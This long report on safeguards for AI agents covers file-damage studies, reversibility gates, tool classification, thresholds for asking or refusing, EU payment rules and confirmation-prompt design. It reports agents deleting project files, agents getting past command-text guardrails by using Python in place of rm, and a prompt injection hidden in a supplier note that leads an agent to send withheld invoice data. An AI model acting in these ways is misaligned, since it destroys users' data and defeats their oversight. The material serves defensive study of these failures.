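A backup can also disappear along with the original, as at PocketOS. Grigorev lost two and a half years of course submissions together with all his automated snapshots, and had to rely on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to recover the data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he writes that AWS support staff restored the whole database in about 24 hours, after he had upgraded to a support plan that costs him an extra 10%.

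### The study of 290 file-damage reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated effect. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair.

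The causes overlap, so the counts add up to more than 290:

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions ignored or lost from memory (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), rigid policy (130) |
| User | 105 | Approving everything automatically (80), prompts too uninformative to judge (31) |

Many guardrails failed because they checked a command's text rather than its effect. A harness might block its own delete function but still let the agent run `rm`, the shell's delete command. If the harness blocks `rm` too, the agent can delete the files with a line of Python. Rigid policies blocked either too much or too little. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

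These figures don't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely post about uneventful sessions. The large share for harnesses may also partly reflect the source of the reports, since 205 of the 290 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the protection into the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. An agent's changes have to pass through it, whatever command the agent uses. Their file system, YoloFS, writes the agent's changes to a separate store and keeps a map from each file path to its current contents. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were until the user commits those changes, which the agent can't do itself.

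After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changed files. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses sensitive reads and asks the user about the particular file. The user's answer can become a rule for that file, whichever command tries to open it.

The test used 11 tasks that looked routine but caused hidden damage, such as running a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code went wrong on ten. With it, the agent spotted and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, including those made by a deployment script that deleted the source folder, which the agent took for normal behaviour. Those changes were still uncommitted, so a user could have rejected them.

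On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced approval requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, not counting the final review before committing. The projects in the damage test had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. Reviewing hundreds of changed files would be much harder. YoloFS also covers only files, so it would not have held back the PocketOS deletion, which was a request sent over the network.

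### POLAR, a gate based on a hand-written map

For tools that act on outside systems, a harness can check before each call whether a way back exists. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that does this using a map written by a person, whom they call the curator. The curator describes how each tool that changes something could be reversed and gives each description a confidence weight *w* between 0 and 1. POLAR turns these into a score:

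- If another tool exactly reverses the action, the score is *w*.
- If the action can be reversed only under some condition, the score is *w* when the current data meet the condition and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool compensates at a loss, the score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- If the action uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

Suppose the curator gives a flight change a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for the rebooking fee. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so this call runs. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76, and POLAR would replace the call with a refusal. For a sequence of actions, POLAR uses the lowest score of any action in it.

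Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with six models and 150 attempted runs per combination. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had scored highest without the gate scored lower with it. Retail scores mostly fell, by as much as 0.24. The map classed returns and exchanges as having outside effects, so POLAR blocked them even when the customer had asked for them. With one model, it blocked returns of delivered items 150 times.

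The map may have contributed little to the airline gains. In a further test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline map contains none, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 rise with the full map. The reward also does not measure prevented harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes the same problem in other agent benchmarks, which count an irreversible action as correct if it completes the task.

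Kang and colleagues did not measure how long the map took to write. The curator has to examine every tool that changes something, look for an inverse, and set weights for confidence and loss. A new business with different tools needs a new map. Mistakes can be dangerous. If the curator lists a way to compensate for an action but forgets to record that the action is irreversible, POLAR may let the call through, and it never tests whether the compensation works.

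A larger map gives some idea of how hard the judgements are. Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count possible notifications to outsiders, so two careful people could use the same five classes and get different maps.

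### Letting a model sort the tools

Taking the classes from the annotations that developers attach to their tools would be less work, but annotations can't indicate whether a later action could compensate for a tool's effects. When Waghmare and Sufi translated annotations into their classes, the result differed from their own draft classification for 118 of 481 tools.

A model could instead read each tool's description and label it. Yan tested this with Claude Sonnet 5, which received the name, description and argument list of each tool. Three people had independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and had largely agreed with one another. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions and kept 100 for the test. (Yan's separate experiment with users relied on fixed labels, so the model's mistakes did not affect it.)

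On the unseen tools, the model matched the human labels for the main action 90% of the time. It matched the complete set of actions for only 69%, which matters because a tool that mainly updates records may also send an email. It matched the labels for data sensitivity 78% of the time and for externality 87%. Searching for keywords such as "delete" was less accurate, matching the main action for 78% of all 120 tools.

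Yan then simulated a rule that blocked each type of action in turn. Using the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped little because the model gave most of its mistakes high confidence scores. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

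The 14% miss rate is per tool, not per call. Yan's software labels a tool when it first discovers it and reuses the label, so a mislabelled delete tool could get past the rule on every call. The model also isn't given the arguments of a call, so it can't distinguish a push to a private repository from a push to a public one. Yan did not test tool descriptions written to deceive the model, and concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on their own.

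## Setting the threshold: when to act, ask or refuse

Even with a rule for each class of action, the shop still has to decide whether to hold an $80 refund and let a $40 one through. Each review takes somebody's time, and it prevents a loss only if the action was wrong and the reviewer notices. So the shop has to compare the time reviews take with the losses they prevent.

### The basic rule

The comparison needs six quantities:

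- *p*, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action runs
- *r*, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops
- *c*, the cost of asking, which is mostly the reviewer's time and the delay
- *f*, the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake
- *b*, the benefit lost each time that happens

If the harness runs the action at once, the average loss is p·L. If it asks first, the reviewer still misses some wrong actions, which leaves a loss of p·(1 − r)·L. Asking also costs c every time, and mistaken refusals add (1 − p)·f·b on average. Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides shows that asking is cheaper than running when

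```
p·r·L  >  c + (1 − p)·f·b
```

The left side is the loss that asking prevents, and the right side is what asking costs.

Suppose an agent changes settings on a live server. One change in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong change costs $10,000, and each confirmation prompt takes a minute of an engineer's time, worth $1. The engineer never refuses a good change, so f is 0. If the agent makes every change without asking, the average loss is $10 per change.

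| Share of wrong changes the engineer stops | Loss prevented per prompt | Net result after the $1 cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.89 | $8.90 | $7.90 gained |
| 0.136 | $1.36 | $0.36 gained |
| 0.05 | $0.50 | $0.50 lost |

An engineer who stops only 5% of wrong changes is not worth asking, and a later section shows that measured catch rates vary widely. If the company can undo a wrong change for $100, the average loss falls to 10 cents per change, so a $1 prompt costs more than it saves, even if the engineer catches every wrong change. The undo mechanism saves $9.90 per change, which is more than the best reviewer in the table saves, and it needs no one's attention until something goes wrong.

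Mistaken refusals can also make a confirmation prompt cost more than it saves. If a good change is worth $20 and the engineer refuses 5% of good changes, asking costs about $2 instead of $1, which is more than the $1.36 in losses it prevents.

Deployers often want the rule as a limit. With f at 0, the rule is to ask when L exceeds c / (p·r). The shop gets 1% of its refunds wrong. If a check costs $1 and staff catch 89% of the errors, the limit is about $112, so the $80 refund should go through without a check. A $50 limit would make sense only if a check cost less than about 45 cents. If staff catch 13.6% of errors, the limit rises to about $735. The worse the reviewers are, the fewer refunds the shop should send them, though it then needs some other protection against large mistakes.

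The rule compares asking only with running, but sometimes refusing is better than either. If good changes in the server example are worth $20 and 1% of all changes are wrong, running a change unchecked loses $80.20 on average. Asking the engineer who catches 89% of wrong changes gains $7.80. Asking the one who catches 13.6% loses $67.60, which is better than not asking but much worse than refusing the change. A harness that has only a weak reviewer should therefore refuse some actions that would be worth sending to a strong one.

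The same calculation applies when software reviews the output. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, advise checking an output when the expected cost of acting on it unchecked exceeds that of checking it, including the cost of the checker's errors. They illustrate this with a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It caught seven of the 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected one of the 55 valid ones. If each check costs $1 and each wrongly rejected plan costs $20, checking is worthwhile only if executing an invalid plan costs more than about $17.

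### Acting, asking and doing nothing in LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to this choice. Horvitz's system at Microsoft, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing.

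Each option has two utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. These values are invented for illustration:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If *q* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility is *q* for acting, 0.6 + 0.2*q* for asking, and 0.8 − 0.4*q* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when *q* is below 1/3, asking is best between 1/3 and 3/4, and acting is best above 3/4. These two values are the thresholds, and at run time LookOut only had to compare *q* with them.

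The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the system does nothing, so the threshold for acting is lower. If interruptions became more disruptive and both utilities in the "Ask" row fell by 0.15, asking would never be the best option, and the system should go directly from doing nothing to acting.

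LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a directly chosen threshold still implies utilities, even if nobody has written them down. This also applies to a $50 threshold that a shop manager picks because it feels right.

"Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" recommends that a system do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly. When LookOut, the paper's scheduling assistant, couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. Similarly, an agent unsure about a refund can draft it instead of issuing it.

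Asking is easier to justify in LookOut than in most agents because users know whether they want an appointment. A person approving a shell command may know what they want but not realize that the command will do something else. The basic rule has a separate term, r, for that reason.

### Estimating the chance of an error

The obvious way to estimate p is to count the model's past mistakes, but the count must include any that another component later corrected. In the blocks experiment, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid. After a conventional program had checked the plans and sent invalid ones back for revision, 88 were valid. Anyone who mistook the final 12% failure rate for the model's own and removed the checker to save money would face a 60% failure rate. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend recording each output before any other component acts on it.

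Showing that p is small takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is wrong, a deployer needs about 3,000 independent actions in a row without an error. A shop with 500 refunds a day could collect those in six days. A company whose agent changes the database structure once a week would need 58 years, so its estimate of p will be largely a guess.

The estimate also goes out of date when the supplier updates the model or the agent starts receiving different requests. A deployer who stops checking because the agent has been reliable will not notice a decline. Samani and Atkeson suggest continuing to check a random sample. This takes little work and also measures the actions that a threshold would otherwise let through unseen.

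Using one value of p for all actions can be misleading too. If fraudsters mostly ask for large refunds, the error rate could average 1% overall but be 10% for refunds above $500. The shop should set its limit using the error rate for refunds near that limit.

### When the loss is unbounded or falls on others

L is often harder to estimate than p. Before it lost a volume and the backups along with it, PocketOS might reasonably have estimated that losing a volume would mean a few hours' work.

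Suppose the company with the live server can't say whether a wrong change would cost $10,000 or $10 million. With p back at 0.1% and an engineer who catches 89% of errors, asking for approval still leaves an average loss of $1.10 per change in the first case and $1,100 in the second. In the second case, a change worth less than $1,100 would not be worth making, even with the engineer's approval. If nobody can put a believable upper limit on L, nobody can put one on the remaining loss either, unless the reviewer catches every error.

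A practical approach is to limit the possible harm before calculating a threshold, using a spending cap, a narrower credential or a delay before permanent deletion. For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism, such as a program that approves a plan only if it obeys fixed rules. Like any enforced limit, such a mechanism covers only violations that somebody has defined in advance. If neither kind of protection exists, the remaining option is to refuse.

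L should also include losses to people outside the company, which a deployer has little financial reason to count. Suppose a wrong action costs the deployer $500 and its customers $9,500, again with a 0.1% chance of error. The deployer's own average loss is 50 cents, so it will skip a $1 prompt. The average loss to the deployer and its customers together is $10, so the prompt would be worth having even with a mediocre reviewer. The people renting cars from PocketOS's customers had no say in whether Railway should ask before deleting a volume. Liability rules can make the deployer pay for such losses, and a regulator can set the threshold directly, as the European Union has done for payments.

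### Thresholds calibrated to a success rate

A deployer who can't quantify the harm of an error may still be able to say how many errors are acceptable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a robot planner that turns a chosen success rate into a threshold for asking for help. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a cut-off on examples with known answers.

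Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The software then prompts the model to choose the right option and uses the probability the model gives each letter as that option's score.

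The cut-off comes from 400 example scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option. For a target success rate of 85%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Note the score that the model gave to the correct option in each of the 400 examples.
2. Sort these scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply 401 by 0.85 and round up, which gives 341.
4. Use the 341st score as the cut-off.

If the 341st score is 0.20, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.20 in a new scenario. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90 and the metal one 0.06, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts. If they get 0.62 and 0.30, both remain and the robot asks which bowl the person means.

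The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples. The score of its correct option is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it makes the cut is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. That figure is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues use a slightly more cautious cut-off because a particular set could give a lower chance.

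The argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. KnowNo reached its 85% target with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, but the planner had to ask for help more often, in 86% of scenarios compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

On a real robot arm sorting toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of trials against a target of 75% and asked for help at 58% of steps. Without help, the robot completed 38%. A simpler method that added up the model's uncalibrated probabilities, tuned to the same planning success, asked for help at 72% of steps. What the robot does at one step of sorting affects what it sees at the next, so the steps are not independent examples. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score in each.

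The guarantee depends on new scenarios being independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration examples. This is plausible for a robot in one kitchen, as long as the kitchen doesn't change much. It is less plausible for an agent that reads email, because an attacker can write messages unlike any of those examples. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly when asked (r = 1 and f = 0 in the basic rule). The robot's description of the scene must also be correct, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it has chosen.

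Guaranteeing a very high success rate takes more examples. With 400 examples, the procedure can't guarantee a failure rate below 1/401, or about 0.25%. For 99.9% success it needs at least 999, and with fewer it has to keep every option and ask every time. Collecting the examples is practical for simple tasks, since labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half.

The target counts all failures equally. An 85% success rate allows 15 failures in 100, whether the robot puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or puts a metal bowl in a microwave. The target is also an average over all scenarios, so the planner could meet it while failing every time on one rare type. A deployer can partly correct for this by calibrating separately for each class of action and setting a stricter target where L is larger, but dangerous actions often have the fewest examples to calibrate on.

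### Placing checks in a long task

Many agents carry out dozens of individually harmless steps, and an error matters mainly because the later steps have to be redone. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model where to put the checks in such a task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. In a recurring pattern, people checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning, corrected the first wrong one and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

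Each of these four activities takes time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

```
T(i, j) = confirm
        + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
        + Σ P(first error is at step m)
            × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]
```

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from a verified step j to the end. This simplified formula uses one fixed time for each activity, while the full model lets the times vary by step. If the check finds no error, the user continues from step j. If the first error was at step m, the user inspects m − i steps, the agent redoes j − m + 1 of them, and the task continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right.

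A program solves this backwards from the end of the task, where V is 0. The correction time can be left out, because somebody has to correct each error wherever the checks are placed.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The expected time for the final step alone is V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), or about 1.53 units. V(4) is on both sides because the agent may get the step wrong again. Repeating the calculation back to the first step shows that the fastest plan is to check after steps 2 and 5, with an expected total of 7.5 units. Checking after every step would take 9.0, and checking only at the end 9.7. The early check helps because the first two steps are the least reliable and an error there would spoil everything after it. If that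 check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the next check comes after step 3 instead of step 5.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each participant worked both with the scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

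Scheduled checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the agent went wrong late. The experiment compared this schedule with a single final check, so it doesn't show that people do better with it than with some simpler schedule. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best policy that placed checks at random used the same number of checks and was only slightly slower, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having roughly the right number.

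The model accounts only for time, not the harm an error can do. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed checks after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success or less. At 99%, it placed only one check, at the end, though about 15% of runs would still contain an error. That error rate is acceptable for filling a shopping cart, but if step 9 deletes a customer's records, a check after step 16 comes too late to prevent it.

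The model assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step and that a check always finds an existing error. In the preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors such as money and risk, and requiring checks on high-stakes actions whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A deployer could use the basic rule to pick out steps that need approval before they run, and the schedule to place checks among the rest.

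### Thresholds in European payment law

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets thresholds of this kind for electronic payments. Payment providers in the European Union must normally authenticate a customer with at least two of three elements: something the customer knows, something the customer has, and a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. Authentication mainly checks who is paying, but like a confirmation step, it interrupts someone to prevent a loss. The regulation lets providers skip authentication when little is at stake.

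For a remote payment, such as an online purchase, the limit is €30. The provider must also keep within one of two running limits since the last authentication, either €100 in total or five payments in a row. Contactless payments in shops have a limit of €50, with running limits of €150 or five payments. Without running limits, a thief with a stolen card could make €29 purchases all day. An agent with a $50 approval limit and no running total could likewise issue twenty $49 refunds without asking anyone.

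Providers can skip authentication for larger remote payments only while their fraud rate stays at or below a ceiling:

| Largest payment | Ceiling for card payments | Ceiling for credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over 90 days. It includes fraudulent payments the provider authenticated and money it later recovered. Multiplying each ceiling by the largest payment it covers gives a rough value for p·L. For cards, the results are 13, 15 and 5 cents, so the ceilings fall steeply enough to keep the average loss small as payments get bigger.

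As well as keeping its fraud rate low, the provider has to analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending or an abnormal location. If its fraud rate exceeds the ceiling, it must report this to the authorities immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the ceiling, it loses the exemption for that type and size of payment, and it can't use it again until its rate has been within the ceiling for a quarter. Auditors must review the method and the reported rates at least once a year.

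Few approval limits for agents include a comparable arrangement. The shop could copy it by allowing refunds under $112 without approval only while the audited error rate stays at or below 1%, and requiring approval for all refunds again if the rate is higher for two quarters. It would need the random sampling that Samani and Atkeson recommend, because it can't measure the error rate of refunds that nobody checks.

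These figures still apply in early December 2026, but a replacement for the wider payment law is close. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote on the new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December, and that most provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029. According to Zammit and Savona of WH Partners, the agreed text keeps multi-factor authentication and clarifies the exemptions for low-value payments and for payments cleared by a provider's risk analysis.

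## Designing the confirmation step

Once the shop has decided to hold an $80 refund for a person's approval, it must choose what that person approves, what appears on the screen and exactly which action the approval allows.

### Forms of confirmation

The simplest confirmation step is a yes-or-no question about one action. A staff member sees "Refund $80 for order 4471?" and clicks a button. Each answer covers one tool call, so an agent that makes 40 calls may ask 40 questions.

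A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent with one checkpoint for its plan and another for the resulting code change. Approving a plan takes fewer decisions, but a plan is usually a list of sentences that a model still has to turn into tool calls. Someone who approves "refund the customers affected by Tuesday's outage" has not seen a list of customers or amounts. The interface in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with a daily assistant, therefore added a check at each step. The model proposed an action, such as `create_alarm`, and the user could run it, comment on it or specify a different one.

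With standing rules, the user decides even earlier, choosing allow, ask or never for a whole class of actions before any of them comes up. Later actions under an allow or never rule need no prompt, but for those under an ask rule, the user still has to answer the yes-or-no question.

The person can also take over the call and edit it. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on AWS, offers both this and the yes-or-no question. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares the two with an assistant that employees use to book time off. In the version called user confirmation, the developer chooses which functions need approval. The agent looks up a leave balance without asking for approval, but a request for three days off brings up Confirm and Reject buttons. If the employee confirms, the agent runs the function with the values on the screen.

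In a design called return of control, the agent passes the proposed tool call to the application instead of executing it. The application shows the employee a form with the start date of the leave and the number of days. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date before the application submits the request.

If the user can edit values after the agent has checked them, the system that carries out the request must check them too. In the example, the agent compares the three days requested with a balance of five before it returns control. If the employee then changes 3 to 100, the agent doesn't check again, so the leave system must refuse the request. Return of control also takes more work to build, and it applies to a whole group of actions, while user confirmation can apply to a single function.

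Both versions suit applications where the user is also the approver. If someone else approves, the deployer has to decide what happens when nobody answers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe option, typically blocking the action.

### Permission systems in research and in products

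Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. Only three of the proposals relied on the user to judge actions as they came up, but four of the five agents did so at least sometimes.

Most of the 21 proposals try to avoid frequent prompts. Twelve reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting users write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the user's request. Eleven express the rules in a formal notation, which leaves less room for ambiguity. Twelve enforce the rules through ordinary code or the user's own decisions, without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three aims.

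Michael and Roesner tested the products in May and June 2026. They set up new accounts, granted permissions such as access to Gmail, gave the agents tasks and then tried to revoke access. The products tended either to ask for approval constantly or to give the user little say. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings that they could find, and it used Gmail without asking.

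Some settings did not work as labeled. Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The harm was small because a draft is easy to delete. But users who wanted a prompt every time could not get one, and could stop the automatic approvals only by blocking the tool.

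Revoking access was also difficult. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had no apparent way inside the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. The research proposals are weaker still, since only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The products may have changed since June. An auditor can repeat the test in an afternoon by trying each setting with a task that should trigger it, then revoking the permission and trying again.

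### An experiment on standing rules

In August 2026 Yan tested whether standing rules protect people better than a prompt for every action. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email and travel. It proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

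Each participant used one of three designs:

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| How it worked | The participant decided on all 18 actions | A model ran eight actions and sent ten to the participant | The participant set four rules, then decided on any action under an "ask" rule |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
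| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% reflects the participants' decisions, not the model's.

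The four rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let another 15 through, and the "never" rules stopped 31.

Participants using their own rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, *r* in the basic rule for when to ask, would therefore be 0.33 instead of 0.60.

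Some of that gap could be a selection effect, because people who objected most strongly to a type of action could choose "never" and would then see no prompt for it. But selection can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. For example, 17 participants with an "ask" rule let the assistant read their private messages and two more had an "allow" rule, so it read the messages of 19 out of 35 people (54%). Among participants asked to approve each action, it read the messages of 12 out of 34 (35%).

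A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, because none of the day's tasks required such access. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not know what the assistant would propose later, so keeping the choice open was reasonable when they set the rule. The experiment can't show why the group approved so much afterwards. The group felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

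The simulation took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. An action can also overreach without causing harm. In the standing-rules group, all 31 participants who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm their flight said yes, and some probably welcomed the call. Other approvals are harder to explain that way. Before the task, participants had said what an assistant should never do on its own initiative, yet they approved 24 of the 56 prompts for matching actions that came up under "ask" rules.

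Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the first round of recruitment because it was smaller than the others. The added participants could not have been assigned to another group, so the final sample was not fully randomised. Among the 94 people recruited in the first round, 16 of whom used standing rules, the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was 25.0 points. The added participants therefore did not create the result, although an estimate based on 16 people using standing rules is imprecise.

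The three designs differed in several ways at once, and the four categories were broad. An "allow" rule for spending would cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. Narrower rules might do better, but the experiment didn't test them. Yan suggests that software could propose rules based on repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still requiring confirmation for new recipients. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

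AWS similarly advises limiting each standing approval to a particular command, resource or pattern of arguments, and making it revocable. The European Commission's payment regulation already allows a narrow approval of this kind. A customer can authenticate once to set up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and the provider need not authenticate the later payments. A comparable rule for the shop might allow a fixed $10 refund for a late delivery, once per order.

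### What the prompt shows

Most participants in Yan's experiment could recognise an unrequested purchase if they read the prompt. Other actions look harmless even to a careful reader. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` seems routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a function name and its arguments may not give the user enough information to judge a request. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to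 send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

To find out what a confirmation prompt should show, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
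| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen displayed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It also showed the restriction in the user's own words and highlighted the log entries that supported the statement. The volunteer had to judge whether sending the file would break the restriction.

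Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjustment, when that information was rearranged into a consequence statement. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have made no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 with either the log or the statement. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the statement.

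The fullest screen took about twice as long to judge as the short description. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the stakes. On the live server discussed earlier, unchecked changes lose $10 each on average and an engineer's minute costs $1. If the rates in the table applied there, the fullest screen would prevent about $3.08 more in losses per change than the short description and take 28 cents more of the engineer's time. The engineer would also refuse another 5.8% of good changes. The fullest screen would still be the better choice unless each mistaken refusal cost more than about $48.

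The rates might not transfer to a real workplace. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, but reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request can get used to approving. Hossain and colleagues also showed only true consequence statements, and they did not preregister their analysis.

In practice, software has to produce those statements. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each call and its effects without relying on the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links the file to everything the agent read to produce it, and to the sources of that material. A file made from raw invoice rows stays linked to them even after it is copied or renamed. When the agent proposes to send the file, the monitor checks the file's origins against the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

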